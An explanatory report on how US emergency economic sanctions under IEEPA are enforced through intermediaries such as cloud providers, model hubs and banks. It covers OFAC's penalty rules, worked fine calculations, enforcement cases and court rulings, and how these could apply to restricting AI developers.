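# Enforcing emergency economic restrictions on AI through cloud providers, banks and other intermediaries

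## What are emergency economic restrictions, and who has to carry them out?

Emergency economic restrictions are government orders that bar people and companies under the government's jurisdiction from dealing with a particular foreign party, country or line of business. They can take effect quickly because the legislature has granted the power in advance. In the United States, most are issued under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The best-known kind is the financial sanction, under which a bank freezes the account of, for example, a Russian oligarch or an arms dealer.

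Officials write these orders, but private companies do most of the work of carrying them out. These companies are intermediaries, meaning that they supply the order's target with a service such as payment, computing, hosting or distribution but are not targets themselves. Banks have done this work for decades. Artificial intelligence adds newer intermediaries, including websites that distribute AI models and companies that rent out computers. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese AI developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026).

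### What IEEPA permits

Congress passed IEEPA to limit an older presidential power. The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 had given presidents control over dealings with wartime enemies, and Congress extended it to peacetime emergencies in the 1930s. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024) recount in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* that congressional committees later discovered the country had been under a state of emergency for more than 40 years. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act in 1976 and IEEPA a year later, which together required reports to Congress and an annual decision on whether to renew each emergency.

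Declared emergencies have remained common despite the new limits. Presidents at first used IEEPA against foreign states and later against terrorists, hackers and people linked to the International Criminal Court. Casey and colleagues counted 77 declared emergencies as of September 2025, with 46 still in effect, the oldest dating from the Iran hostage crisis of 1979. An "emergency" is therefore a legal status that can long outlast any actual crisis.

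IEEPA, codified in the United States Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter, applies only to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or in substantial part from outside the United States. After declaring an emergency over that threat, the president may investigate, regulate, void or prohibit almost any dealing in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, as long as the person or the property is under US jurisdiction. The statute also covers bank payments involving a foreign interest and lets the president demand records, under oath if necessary. Congress exempted personal communications, most humanitarian donations, travel and "informational materials", a category that may matter for published AI models.

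The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, but the ruling did not affect the power to block property, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026).

### From a declaration to a frozen account

The president usually starts by declaring an emergency and signing an executive order that sets out what is forbidden or whom the government may target. IEEPA requires the president to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance" and to report to it immediately afterwards, but the president does not have to wait for a vote.

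Later presidents can build on an emergency that is still in force. In April 2015 an executive order declared one over malicious cyber activity from abroad, and further orders amended it in 2016 and 2021. Biden then reported to Congress on another order under the same emergency. It required record-keeping and reporting on foreign customers of American infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning rented computing power, storage and networking on which customers run their own software. The requirements also covered customers training large AI models that could help in cyberattacks, and Biden authorised the Commerce Secretary to write the rules. A president can bring AI under an existing emergency if the threat is the same, but must declare a new emergency for a new threat.

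More often the work passes to the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that runs most sanctions. OFAC writes regulations for a whole programme or adds a name to its list of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons, the SDN List. According to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), the usual grounds for listing include a party's conduct, its status (such as a role in a certain government) and its ties to someone already blocked, for example through material support. The list holds thousands of names, and anyone can sign up for email alerts when it changes.

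From that point the order depends on companies. Most use screening software to compare their customers, suppliers and transactions with the list. When the software finds a possible match, staff have to decide whether the customer really is the listed party or merely has a similar name. They then choose among three courses:

- **Block** the property, if a blocked person has an interest in it. A bank moves the money into a separate interest-bearing account in the United States, from which it may make only the debits that OFAC authorises.
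- **Reject** the transaction, if the rules forbid it but no blocked person has an interest in it.
- **Proceed**, if the match was false or if an exemption or licence applies.

According to OFAC, a shipping company must block, and so keep, a package in which it finds a blocked person's interest, but it may reject and return one that was merely bound for an embargoed country.

The company must freeze property at once, but it has 10 business days to report a block or a rejection to OFAC. OFAC may therefore wait two weeks to learn who has frozen what. That delay could matter a good deal for a running AI system, though it matters little for a bank deposit. The company must also report blocked property every year and keep the records for 10 years.

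No general rule requires companies to buy screening software. OFAC's basic requirement is that they not breach the sanctions, but it can fine a company that does so unknowingly, so a large business effectively needs the software. IEEPA also protects people from lawsuits over what they do in good faith to comply. A company that is unsure about a customer therefore has good reason to refuse them.

The duty falls on US citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, on everyone inside the United States, and on companies incorporated there, including their foreign branches. Some programmes, such as those on Iran and Cuba, also apply to certain foreign companies that Americans own or control. Other foreign companies have fewer direct obligations, but they are not allowed to cause an American company to break the rules. OFAC can also put a foreign company on the SDN List for giving a blocked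 party material support.

### Blocking, licences and the 50 percent rule

Blocking means freezing a party's property and refusing all dealings with that party. The owner keeps legal title but cannot sell, move or use the property without permission. OFAC defines property to include contracts, intangible assets and interests that may arise only in the future. This definition seems broad enough to cover credit held with a cloud provider as well as money in a bank.

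OFAC grants permission through licences. A specific licence allows a named applicant to carry out a particular transaction, and OFAC decides these applications case by case. A general licence is published and covers a whole class of transactions, so anyone who meets its terms can use it without applying. OFAC can issue one on the day it announces a sanction, so that customers and suppliers know from the start what they may still do. It did so on 19 October 2026 in *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), though under a separate intellectual property law, not IEEPA. If an order cut off a widely used AI service, a general licence could give hospitals or utilities time to switch to another.

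Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, a company is blocked if blocked parties together own 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly, even if the company itself is not on the SDN List. For example, a company is blocked if one blocked person owns 30 percent of it and another owns 20 percent. An intermediary therefore has to find out who owns its customers as well as check their names against the list, and customers that want to hide their owners are unlikely to help.

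Dealing with a company whose sanctioned ownership is below the threshold is not necessarily safe either. Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* calls the rule "a floor, not a ceiling". The law firm cites GVA Capital, a San Francisco investment firm that managed money for the sanctioned Russian oligarch Suleiman Kerimov. GVA had a legal opinion that the investing entity fell outside the rule, but OFAC penalised the firm in 2025 because its senior managers knew that Kerimov still had an interest in the investment. In March 2026 guidance, OFAC (2026) also described how Kerimov had used shell companies and proxies to obscure an interest in a Delaware trust. Software can apply the percentage test if it has the ownership data, but a person has to take the time to judge whether a trust or a relative is a front.

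Companies also freeze property by mistake. According to OFAC, a company that does so because of mistaken identity or a typing error may release the property on its own and file a report. If the company does not accept that it made a mistake, the customer can apply to OFAC for a licence to have the property released.

### Why the state relies on intermediaries

The target of an order is often beyond the reach of American courts, and sometimes nobody knows exactly who it is. But it still needs goods and services from other companies, some of which are in the United States.

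Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* describes one such case. Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The article argues that criminal charges against people in China would be hard to enforce. But the laboratories had to go through Anthropic's servers to gather this material, and Anthropic could close their accounts.

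The same case shows how hard it can be to use that position, because an intermediary can refuse only the customers it recognises. The laboratories used commercial proxy services, which resell access and conceal the real user. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated requests. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

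### Where an AI activity meets an intermediary

Someone who builds or uses an AI model may depend on outside companies at four points.

| Activity | Company involved | What it handles |
|---|---|---|
| Renting computers to train or run a model | An IaaS provider, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud | The customer's account, the machines, storage, network traffic and usage bills |
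| Using a model through API access, that is, by sending requests to its provider's servers | The model's provider, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, or a reseller | The account, the requests and the model's replies |
| Downloading an open-weight model, whose numerical parameters (weights) anyone with suitable hardware can run | A model hub, such as Hugging Face | The model's files and the requests to download them |
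| Paying for any of these | A bank, a card network such as Visa or a payment processor such as Stripe | The payer, the payee, the amount and the date |

These contacts differ most in how long they last. A laboratory that trains a model on rented machines may depend on the cloud provider for weeks, and the provider can switch the machines off at any time. API access is similar because every request goes through the provider. But someone who has downloaded a model and runs it on their own hardware needs nothing more from the hub, and if the model was free, there was no payment to stop.

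One company can also have several of these roles. Google, for example, rents out computers and sells access to its own models. There may also be a reseller between the provider and the user, and then the provider may know only the reseller.

An order need not cover every point. The Just Security article recommends starting with export restrictions on the three Chinese laboratories. A new IEEPA order would then forbid American IaaS providers to supply them with computing power for AI training, and would allow OFAC to block the proxy operators. The government would fully block the laboratories only if they did not change their conduct. Cloud providers would have much to do under the narrow ban and banks would have little, whereas full blocking would bind every American company that deals with the laboratories.

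### Sanctions and export controls

Export restrictions come under a different law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. Recent action on AI has relied on ECRA at least as much as on IEEPA, and news reports can easily blur the two.

ECRA covers the export of an "item", which the United States Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019) chapter defines as a commodity, software or technology. Giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export. BIS can act under ECRA without a declared emergency. It can put a foreign company on its Entity List, after which suppliers need a licence to send that company the items BIS specifies. The listing does not freeze the company's money.

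BIS can also notify a single company by letter that it now needs a licence for a particular export. OFAC has no direct equivalent, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. BIS used such a letter on 12 June 2026 to make Anthropic deny foreign nationals access to two Claude models, and the Commerce Department lifted the restriction on 30 June (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

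The choice of law could decide whether cloud providers have to act at all. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, so a company on the Entity List may still be able to rent American machines that it could not buy. IEEPA can reach services directly, and OFAC's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services. But an IEEPA order, unlike a BIS letter, requires a declared emergency and a foreign threat.

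## How can a company be fined for a breach it did not know about?

A cloud provider that rents servers to a blocked customer breaches an IEEPA order even if the customer signed up under a false name and the provider's screening software found no match. OFAC can fine the provider under strict liability, which applies whether or not a company knew of the breach or was careless. The provider's knowledge and its response once it found out mainly affect the size of the fine.

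### What the law forbids

Section 1705 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, which sets out IEEPA's penalties, makes it unlawful to violate an order, regulation or licence, to attempt or conspire to violate one, or to cause a violation. The government may impose a civil penalty for any of these acts. A criminal conviction also requires wilfulness, which means knowing that the conduct is unlawful. Congress left that requirement out of the civil provision, so OFAC generally does not have to show what a company knew or intended.

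The ban on causing a violation covers companies that lead someone else to break the rules. In May 2026 Adani Enterprises, an Indian conglomerate, agreed to pay $275 million over purchases of liquefied petroleum gas. According to OFAC (2026), Adani bought the gas from a Dubai trader who claimed to supply Omani and Iraqi gas, but red flags should have alerted Adani that it came from Iran. OFAC held Adani responsible for causing American financial institutions to process 32 payments for the gas.

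Similarly, if a foreign cloud reseller rents servers from an American provider and resells access to a blocked laboratory, OFAC could pursue the reseller for causing a violation and the provider for supplying the service.

In 2007, Congress amended the section to prohibit conspiring to commit a violation or causing one. The same law raised the maximum civil penalty to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The maximum had been $50,000 since March 2006 and $10,000 before that.

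OFAC adjusts the fixed figure for inflation. *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (OFAC, 2025) raised it to $377,700, and it stayed there in 2026 because the government cancelled that year's adjustment. This maximum applies to each violation, so a company that handles thousands of small transactions can face a theoretical maximum far larger than what it earned from them.

The government has 10 years from a violation to begin a case. Congress doubled the period from five years in April 2024, and OFAC then lengthened its record-keeping requirement to match (*Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations*, 2025). A provider that serves a blocked customer in 2026 could receive a penalty notice in 2036, when the staff who approved the account may have left.

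### How OFAC sets the amount

OFAC does not fine every company that breaches an order. Its *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (2009, since amended) allow it to close a case without action, send a cautionary letter, or issue a formal finding of violation without a fine. It can also revoke a licence, order the company to stop, or refer the case to prosecutors.

If OFAC decides a fine is appropriate, it starts from a base penalty that depends on two questions. One is whether the case is "egregious", OFAC's term for a particularly serious violation. The Director or Deputy Director decides this, giving most weight to whether the company acted wilfully or recklessly and whether its managers knew, or had reason to know, about the conduct.

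The other question is whether the company made a voluntary self-disclosure, which means reporting its own breach before the government learns of it (or, under the guidelines, at the same time). The table below shows the current base penalties.

| | Company disclosed the breach | Company did not disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| **Not egregious** | Half the transaction value, up to $188,850 per violation | The "applicable schedule amount", up to $377,700 per violation |
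| **Egregious** | Half the statutory maximum | The statutory maximum |

The schedule amount depends on which value band the transaction falls into. For most bands, it is the top of the band. A transaction under $1,000 has a schedule amount of $1,000, one between $1,000 and $10,000 has an amount of $10,000, and the next three bands have amounts of $25,000, $50,000 and $100,000. In 2020 OFAC set the amount at $200,000 for transactions between $100,000 and $200,000. For anything larger, the amount is the current cap of $377,700.

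OFAC then raises or lowers the penalty from the base amount. Its guidelines list 11 "General Factors", including the harm to the sanctions programme, the company's size and sophistication, its compliance programme and its response to the breach. The guidelines give percentages for only two reductions. A company with no penalty or finding of violation in the previous five years generally gets up to 25 percent off. One that cooperates substantially, but did not qualify for self-disclosure, generally gets between 25 and 40 percent off.

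OFAC considers whether a breach happened immediately after a new rule or a new name on the SDN List, which matters especially for sudden orders. The draft guidelines said "soon", but OFAC changed this to "immediately" to make clear that leniency was unlikely after the initial period. There is no grace period, so a provider that takes two days to find and disconnect a newly blocked customer has still breached the order, unless a general licence covers those two days.

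The fines for late reports are much smaller. A company that files a required report up to 30 days late can be fined at most $3,642, plus further charges if the delay continues or the report concerns blocked property. Companies therefore have a strong financial reason to stop dealing with a blocked customer, but only a weak one to tell OFAC quickly that they have done so.

### A worked example

Suppose a cloud provider sends a customer 12 monthly invoices of $30,000 each, the customer was on the SDN List all year, and OFAC treats each invoice as one violation. The statutory maximum for each violation is the fixed figure of $377,700, because twice the value of an invoice is only $60,000. The schedule amount is $50,000, because $30,000 falls in the band between $25,000 and $50,000.

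| Case | Calculation | Base penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious, disclosed | 12 × $15,000 | $180,000 |
| Not egregious, not disclosed | 12 × $50,000 | $600,000 |
| Egregious, disclosed | 12 × $188,850 | $2,266,200 |
| Egregious, not disclosed | 12 × $377,700 | $4,532,400 |

The provider earned $360,000 in every case, but the highest base penalty is about 25 times the lowest. If the provider did not disclose the breach but later cooperated enough to get a 40 percent reduction, the $600,000 penalty would fall to $360,000.

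The fine also depends on how the provider bills its customers. If the provider sent a single annual invoice for $360,000, the statutory maximum would be twice that transaction. The fine for an egregious breach that the provider did not disclose would then be at most $720,000 instead of $4.5 million, for the same computers and customer.

A provider that discovers the 12 invoices has to decide whether to report them. The fine is $180,000 if it reports them, and $600,000 if it stays silent but OFAC finds out and treats the case as non-egregious. A company that considered only the fines might therefore stay silent if it put the chance of discovery below 30 percent. However, hiding the breach could lead OFAC to treat the case as egregious, which would raise the fine to $4,532,400. The expected fine would then be lower for staying silent only if the chance of discovery over 10 years were below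 about 4 percent.

Suppose a bank recognises the blocked customer, stops the customer's next payment and reports this to OFAC, as the law requires. The provider then gets no credit for disclosing that breach or similar ones itself, even if its report arrived before the bank's. Banking and securities groups objected to this rule when OFAC consulted on the guidelines. OFAC replied that the credit is meant to bring in information it would not otherwise receive.

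These calculations start from the price of the service, which may have little to do with the danger. A customer could use $30,000 worth of computing to train a harmless translation model or to prepare a cyberattack, and the base penalty would be the same. OFAC can take the harm into account after setting the base penalty. For a free service, the guidelines allow OFAC to consider the market value or the benefit to the sanctioned party.

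### Amazon and Microsoft

Two of the largest cloud companies have paid OFAC fines, although neither case was about AI. Amazon's case was mostly about retail orders. According to OFAC (2020), Amazon accepted orders between 2011 and 2018 from people in Crimea, Iran and Syria, from embassies of sanctioned countries, and from people on the SDN List.

Amazon's automated screening missed obvious matches. It did not flag an address in "Yalta, Krimea" for either the city's name or the alternative spelling of Crimea. It missed orders addressed to Iranian embassies. In several hundred instances it failed to flag the correctly spelled names and addresses of people on the SDN List.

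OFAC did not publish a total number of violations. The transactions were worth about $269,000, and the statutory maximum penalty was more than $1.03 billion. Amazon had disclosed the violations and OFAC judged them non-egregious, so the base penalty was half the transaction value, or $134,523. Amazon paid that amount, about 0.013% of the maximum.

The case also included a reporting failure that could easily recur under an AI order. A general licence had allowed companies to wind down their business in Crimea, provided that they reported the transactions within 10 days of finishing. Amazon reported 245 transactions on time and another 362 much later. OFAC treated the licence as void for those 362, which turned permitted sales into apparent violations. (OFAC uses the word "apparent" because a company that settles does so without a final ruling that it broke the law.)

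Microsoft's case is closer to the problem cloud and AI companies face, because it involved resellers and services that continued after the sale. OFAC (2023) counted 1,339 apparent violations between July 2012 and April 2019, most of them involving blocked Russian companies or people in Crimea. Microsoft sold software licences in bulk through other companies and often did not obtain complete or accurate information about the final customers. Those customers then downloaded and activated the software using Microsoft's servers in the United States and Ireland.

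Even when Microsoft knew who the customer was, its screening had several gaps:

- It did not combine names, addresses and tax numbers held in different databases.
- It missed companies that were blocked only under the 50 percent rule.
- It missed names in Cyrillic or Chinese script, although many customers supplied their details that way.
- In a number of cases, Microsoft did not promptly recheck existing customers after OFAC changed the SDN List.

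Some employees also got around the screening deliberately. After Microsoft turned away a subsidiary of Stroygazmontazh, a blocked Russian company, employees in Russia used a pseudonym to arrange orders for the subsidiary.

The sales were worth about $12.1 million, and the statutory maximum penalty was about $404.6 million. Microsoft paid OFAC $2,980,265.86, half the base penalty. It also settled with BIS for $624,013 over related breaches of export controls. BIS credited $276,382 of that because of the OFAC settlement.

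OFAC listed Microsoft's "reckless disregard" for sanctions as an aggravating factor but still classed the case as non-egregious. This is a little surprising, since recklessness is one of the factors that weigh most heavily in that decision. However, OFAC found no evidence that managers in the United States had known about the sales, and Microsoft had discovered them through a review it began itself. A company reading the guidelines could not be confident of getting the same treatment.

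### More recent cases

Financial technology companies have settled similar cases since then. Interactive Brokers, an online brokerage, agreed in July 2025 to pay about $11.8 million. The company had disclosed its violations, and OFAC judged them non-egregious. JD Supra's *OFAC Enforcement Spotlight* put the maximum possible penalty at more than $5 billion.

Exodus, which makes software for holding cryptocurrency, settled in December 2025 for about $3.1 million over services to users in Iran. In March 2026 the parent of a group of online brokers and trading technology companies agreed to pay $1,110,661. According to KPMG's *OFAC announces settlement with online brokerage firm for violations of sanctions programs* (2026), the group had served people in Iran, Syria and Crimea and had disclosed 481 apparent violations over about a year.

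Companies that do not disclose a breach pay larger penalties for comparable conduct. IPI, a private equity firm that invests in data centres, faced a base penalty of $14,356,690 and settled for about $11.5 million. Hughes Hubbard's *Sanctions in a Snap* reports that OFAC gave IPI only limited credit for cooperating because its early cooperation had been "unsatisfactory". OFAC also stressed that sanctions carry strict liability, and that it would give weight to legal advice only if the lawyers had seen all the material information from across the organisation.

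OFAC also pursues companies with no special connection to finance or technology. IMG Academy, a Florida school and sports training centre, paid $1.72 million for 89 apparent violations of sanctions rules on drug traffickers after dealing with two sanctioned people over tuition and other payments. Those rules rest on a different statute from IEEPA. According to Hughes Hubbard's *Sanctions in a Snap* (2026), OFAC applied the schedule amount without adjusting it because the aggravating and mitigating factors offset each other.

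An individual can also face a large fine. OFAC (2026) announced in February that one person had agreed to pay $3,777,000 for 20 apparent violations, after helping to manage four Syrian real estate companies. That is exactly half the maximum penalty for 20 violations.

Sidley's *Five Key Takeaways From 2025 U.S. Sanctions Enforcement* counted only 11 settlements and three penalty notices in 2025. They were worth more than $265 million, compared with about $49 million in 2024, and the GVA Capital case accounted for about 81 percent of the 2025 total. In *The State of OFAC Sanctions Enforcement in 2025-26*, Carey, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) found a common expectation in the 2025 cases that companies should look past legal formalities to the economic reality of a relationship. For a cloud provider, that could mean asking who actually uses an account, as well as whose name is on the contract.

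### Does strict liability make companies more careful?

The main argument for strict liability is that a company knows far more about its customers than the government does, and can choose how closely to check them. If OFAC had to prove knowledge, a company could protect itself by asking few questions. OFAC made a related point in 2009, when a commenter asked it to stop considering whether a company had "reason to know" of a breach. OFAC refused because the change would encourage wilful blindness.

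The settlements offer some support for this argument. Amazon added staff and automated controls, and improved its blocking of internet addresses in sanctioned places. Microsoft set up an investigative team that works in 16 foreign languages, began screening customers continuously, and changed its procedures so that it could disable a sanctioned party's access. An emergency AI order would depend on systems like these.

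But both companies made these improvements only after they had found the violations. They had been strictly liable for the roughly seven years that their screening failed, and the threat of fines had not led Amazon to screen for a common misspelling of Crimea. The fines were small for companies of their size. Strict liability seems more likely to encourage companies to fix and report problems they have discovered than to prevent those problems.

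Critics object that strict liability punishes careful companies as well as careless ones. A cloud provider could check a customer's passport, company records and bank details and still be liable if the documents were good forgeries. Careful companies may even be more exposed in one respect, because they are more likely to find their own past breaches, as Microsoft did in its own review. A company that never looks may never have to decide whether to report a breach, and OFAC, which took only 14 enforcement actions in a year, may never discover it.

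OFAC's guidelines answer much of this objection because, although liability is strict, the punishment in practice depends largely on fault. A company with a sound compliance programme may receive a cautionary letter or no penalty at all, and how careless the company was accounts for much of the difference between the lowest and highest fines.

Companies cannot count on leniency, because it is at OFAC's discretion. In 2009, commenters asked OFAC to promise not to fine companies for minor or isolated failings, and to disregard the acts of rogue employees where a company had a reasonable compliance programme. OFAC declined both requests. A large cloud provider can probably tolerate that uncertainty, because it can afford good screening and lawyers. A small hosting company has more reason to complain, and may find it cheaper to turn away any customer it has doubts about.

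### What the courts have limited

OFAC investigates a case, proposes the fine and makes the final decision itself. It sends the company a pre-penalty notice, considers any written reply and then issues a penalty notice. There is no appeal within the agency, which rejected that suggestion in 2009, so a company that wants an independent decision has to go to federal court. In September 2026 OFAC moved its penalty procedures from more than 100 separate subparts of its regulations into a single new part, but the law firm Baker McKenzie describes the new rules as a record of OFAC's existing practice.

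In *Epsilon Electronics v. Treasury* (2017), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., largely sided with OFAC. Epsilon, a California company, had sold car audio equipment to a Dubai distributor that did business in Iran. OFAC fined it about $4.07 million over 39 shipments. The court held that OFAC had to prove only that Epsilon had reason to know the distributor intended to send the goods to Iran, not that they had arrived there.

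The court upheld OFAC's findings on 34 of the shipments. It sent the other five back because OFAC had not properly explained why it discounted emails suggesting that the distributor would sell those goods in Dubai.

The "reason to know" test in *Epsilon* came from the Iran regulations on exports through third countries. Civil liability under IEEPA is therefore not always strict, because a regulation can add a knowledge requirement. The decision could still cause problems for a cloud provider that sells through resellers. Under a similarly worded regulation, OFAC might rely on public evidence that a reseller serves a forbidden market, without tracing any server to a forbidden user.

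OFAC lost *Exxon v. Mnuchin* (2019). In 2014 Exxon had signed agreements with Rosneft, a Russian state oil company that OFAC had not blocked. Rosneft's head, Igor Sechin, who was on the SDN List, signed for the company. OFAC fined Exxon $2 million for receiving services from Sechin. A federal judge in Texas threw out the fine because the regulations had not given Exxon fair notice that they prohibited accepting a listed person's signature on behalf of an unblocked company.

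This ruling protects a company that could not have known what the rule meant, but not one that understood the rule and did not know who its customer was. It comes from a single trial court, so other judges do not have to follow it. Even so, it could matter for an AI order that officials draft in only a few days. If the order bans services for "advanced" models without saying which models count, a company might challenge a fine on the same ground.

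In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, could not use its in-house judges to impose fines for securities fraud. The defendant had a Seventh Amendment right to a jury trial because the fines were meant to punish and deter, and the claim closely resembled common-law fraud. The ruling could have consequences beyond securities fraud.

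OFAC's fines look vulnerable on the first of these grounds. Its own guidelines describe penalties as a deterrent, and it gives companies less procedural protection than the SEC did, since IEEPA cases involve no hearing before a judge of any kind. The second ground is more favourable to OFAC, because dealing with a blocked party has no obvious equivalent in common law. The Court also preserved an exception for cases about "public rights", such as immigration and customs duties, which Congress can assign to agencies. Sanctions concern foreign commerce and national security, so the government has a reasonable argument that the exception covers them too.

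The government could also argue that a company can get a court hearing by refusing to pay, since the Justice Department may then have to sue for the money. That argument leaves open whether such a hearing would satisfy the Seventh Amendment, and *Jarkesy* did not involve sanctions.

If courts applied *Jarkesy* to OFAC, the agency would have to take contested fines to a jury. This would give companies more bargaining power in settlement talks, and OFAC resolves most of its cases by settlement. Companies would still have to block the same customers, and a jury could still find them liable without proof that they knew about the breach.

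## When does a breach become a crime?

A breach of an IEEPA order becomes a crime when it is wilful. A judge can then imprison an individual for up to 20 years and fine an individual or a company up to $1 million, under the same section of the U.S. Code that sets the civil penalties. The same limits apply to anyone who wilfully attempts or conspires to breach an order, or who aids and abets a breach. A cloud provider that knowingly serves a blocked laboratory commits the offence itself, and a consultant who helps disguise the account could be guilty of aiding and abetting. The 10-year time limit also applies to indictments.

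Companies may have to pay far more than $1 million. A separate federal law allows a fine of up to twice the gain or loss from a crime, and a court can also order a company to forfeit money connected with the offence.

### What prosecutors have to prove

The usual test for wilfulness comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Bryan v. United States* (1998). Bryan used other people to buy pistols in Ohio, assured them that he would file off the serial numbers, and resold the guns on street corners in Brooklyn. There was no evidence that he had heard of the federal law requiring gun dealers to have a licence. The Court upheld his conviction because he knew his conduct was unlawful, even if he did not know which law he was breaking. For some tax and cash-reporting offences, prosecutors must also prove that the defendant knew of the particular legal duty, because the rules are so technical that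 people could break them while believing they were acting innocently.

Sanctions rules are technical too, and in practice judges have required juries to find slightly more specific knowledge than *Bryan* does. The federal appeals court in New York applied *Bryan* to IEEPA in 2004, in *United States of America v. Homa International Trading Corp* (reproduced on FindLaw). The trial judge there had told jurors that the defendant must have known his money transfers violated the Iranian embargo. The Eleventh Circuit approved a similar instruction about the bans on exporting and re-exporting goods to Iran in *United States of America v. Jalal Hajavi* (2025). Hajavi had to know that the conduct was illegal, but he did not need to have read the regulations.

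The Eleventh Circuit also requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the conduct a violation. A cloud provider that believed a customer's forged documents would therefore not have committed a crime, but OFAC could still fine it.

A government warning makes both kinds of knowledge much easier to prove. Mazyar Gavidel, the defendant in the New York case, ran a money-transfer business in Manhattan. His bank twice refused transfers that it suspected were meant for Iran, and each time OFAC wrote to him, asking about his dealings there and pointing out the rules. Gavidel carried on, using code words that made the transfers sound like sales of newspapers or tea. The appeals court relied on the letters and the secrecy in finding that he had acted wilfully.

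Hajavi, who exported construction equipment from Florida, had received even clearer warnings. In 2009 he received a subpoena stating that US rules prohibited most trade with Iran. In August 2014 a BIS agent spent about 45 minutes explaining that he could not avoid those rules by shipping through the United Arab Emirates, and that an exporter "can't self-blind". About 17 months later he shipped a drill to Iran by that route. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to two years in prison.

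Officials could use the same method on the first day of an emergency AI order, by sending the order and a list of accounts to the legal departments of the largest cloud providers. A provider that kept those accounts running could hardly claim not to know about the customer or the law. A press release or a new entry on the SDN List would be weaker evidence of knowledge, because prosecutors would have to show that someone at the company had seen it and connected it with the account. One employee may be enough, since a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

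A letter would not remove every defence. If the order were unclear about which models or services it covered, a provider might honestly believe, perhaps on its lawyers' advice, that a particular account fell outside it. That belief would count against wilfulness even if it was wrong. Vague drafting therefore weakens the threat of criminal liability more than that of civil liability.

### How prosecutors reach foreign companies

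IEEPA bans causing a violation, and prosecutors can use that ban against foreign companies, as OFAC did with Adani. Foreign companies most often cause a violation through a payment in dollars.

BNP Paribas, a French bank, moved billions of dollars through the American financial system for sanctioned Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients. The bank pleaded guilty to one count of conspiring from 2004 to 2012 to violate IEEPA and the Trading with the Enemy Act, according to the Justice Department's *BNP Paribas Pleads Guilty In Manhattan Federal Court* (2014). Sharecast's *BNP Paribas sentenced to five-year probation for violating US sanctions* reports that a judge ordered the bank to forfeit $8.83 billion and pay a $140 million fine, and that it was the first global bank to plead guilty to sanctions violations.

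The United States could prosecute Binance, the cryptocurrency exchange, because it had American customers. Between January 2018 and May 2022, its automated system matched US users with users in Iran in trades worth more than $898 million. Binance pleaded guilty in November 2023 to violating IEEPA, running an unlicensed money-transmitting business and breaking anti-money-laundering rules, and agreed to pay about $4.3 billion. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty only to an anti-money-laundering offence and received four months in prison. President Trump pardoned Zhao in October 2025, but the pardon did not cover the company.

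Using servers in the United States can expose a foreign company to US prosecution, just as using dollars can. SAP, a German software company, supplied software updates to users in Iran and let about 2,360 people there use cloud services that its subsidiaries ran from the United States. In 2021 it signed a non-prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors promise not to bring charges if the company meets certain conditions. SAP admitted to several million dollars in profit, according to Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van (2026), in *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures*.

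SAP's case is the closest of these to what an AI order might involve. A foreign reseller that knowingly served a blocked laboratory from American servers would risk prosecution as well as an OFAC fine. If the reseller owned its servers, kept them abroad and took payment in local currency, prosecutors would have far fewer grounds for a case.

### Cases against individuals

Virgil Griffith, an American who worked on the Ethereum cryptocurrency, spoke at a cryptocurrency conference in Pyongyang in April 2019 after the State Department had refused him permission to travel to North Korea. He pleaded guilty in September 2021 to conspiring to violate IEEPA, and in April 2022 a judge sentenced him to 63 months in prison and fined him $100,000. The judge later cut the prison term to 56 months. The service Griffith provided was technical advice, so a person can commit this crime without sending goods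 or money.

Tomás Niembro Concha was chief executive of Nodus International Bank, a Puerto Rican bank that failed in 2023. In March 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit wire fraud and to violate IEEPA. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he had fraudulently obtained at least $24.9 million from the bank and conspired to evade sanctions tied to Venezuela's state oil company. He agreed to forfeit at least $16.9 million, according to Willkie's *Former CEO of Nodus International pleads guilty to wire fraud* (2026), and the court scheduled his sentencing for 8 June. His guilty plea is weak evidence of how prosecutors would treat an executive who was merely slow to carry out an order, because he was also defrauding his own bank.

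The case against Roman Storm is harder to interpret. Storm co-founded Tornado Cash, software that mixes different people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. Prosecutors accused him of helping to launder more than $1 billion, including money stolen by North Korean hackers. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the money-laundering and sanctions charges. The DeFi Education Fund, which campaigns for cryptocurrency developers, says the conviction carries a maximum sentence of five years.

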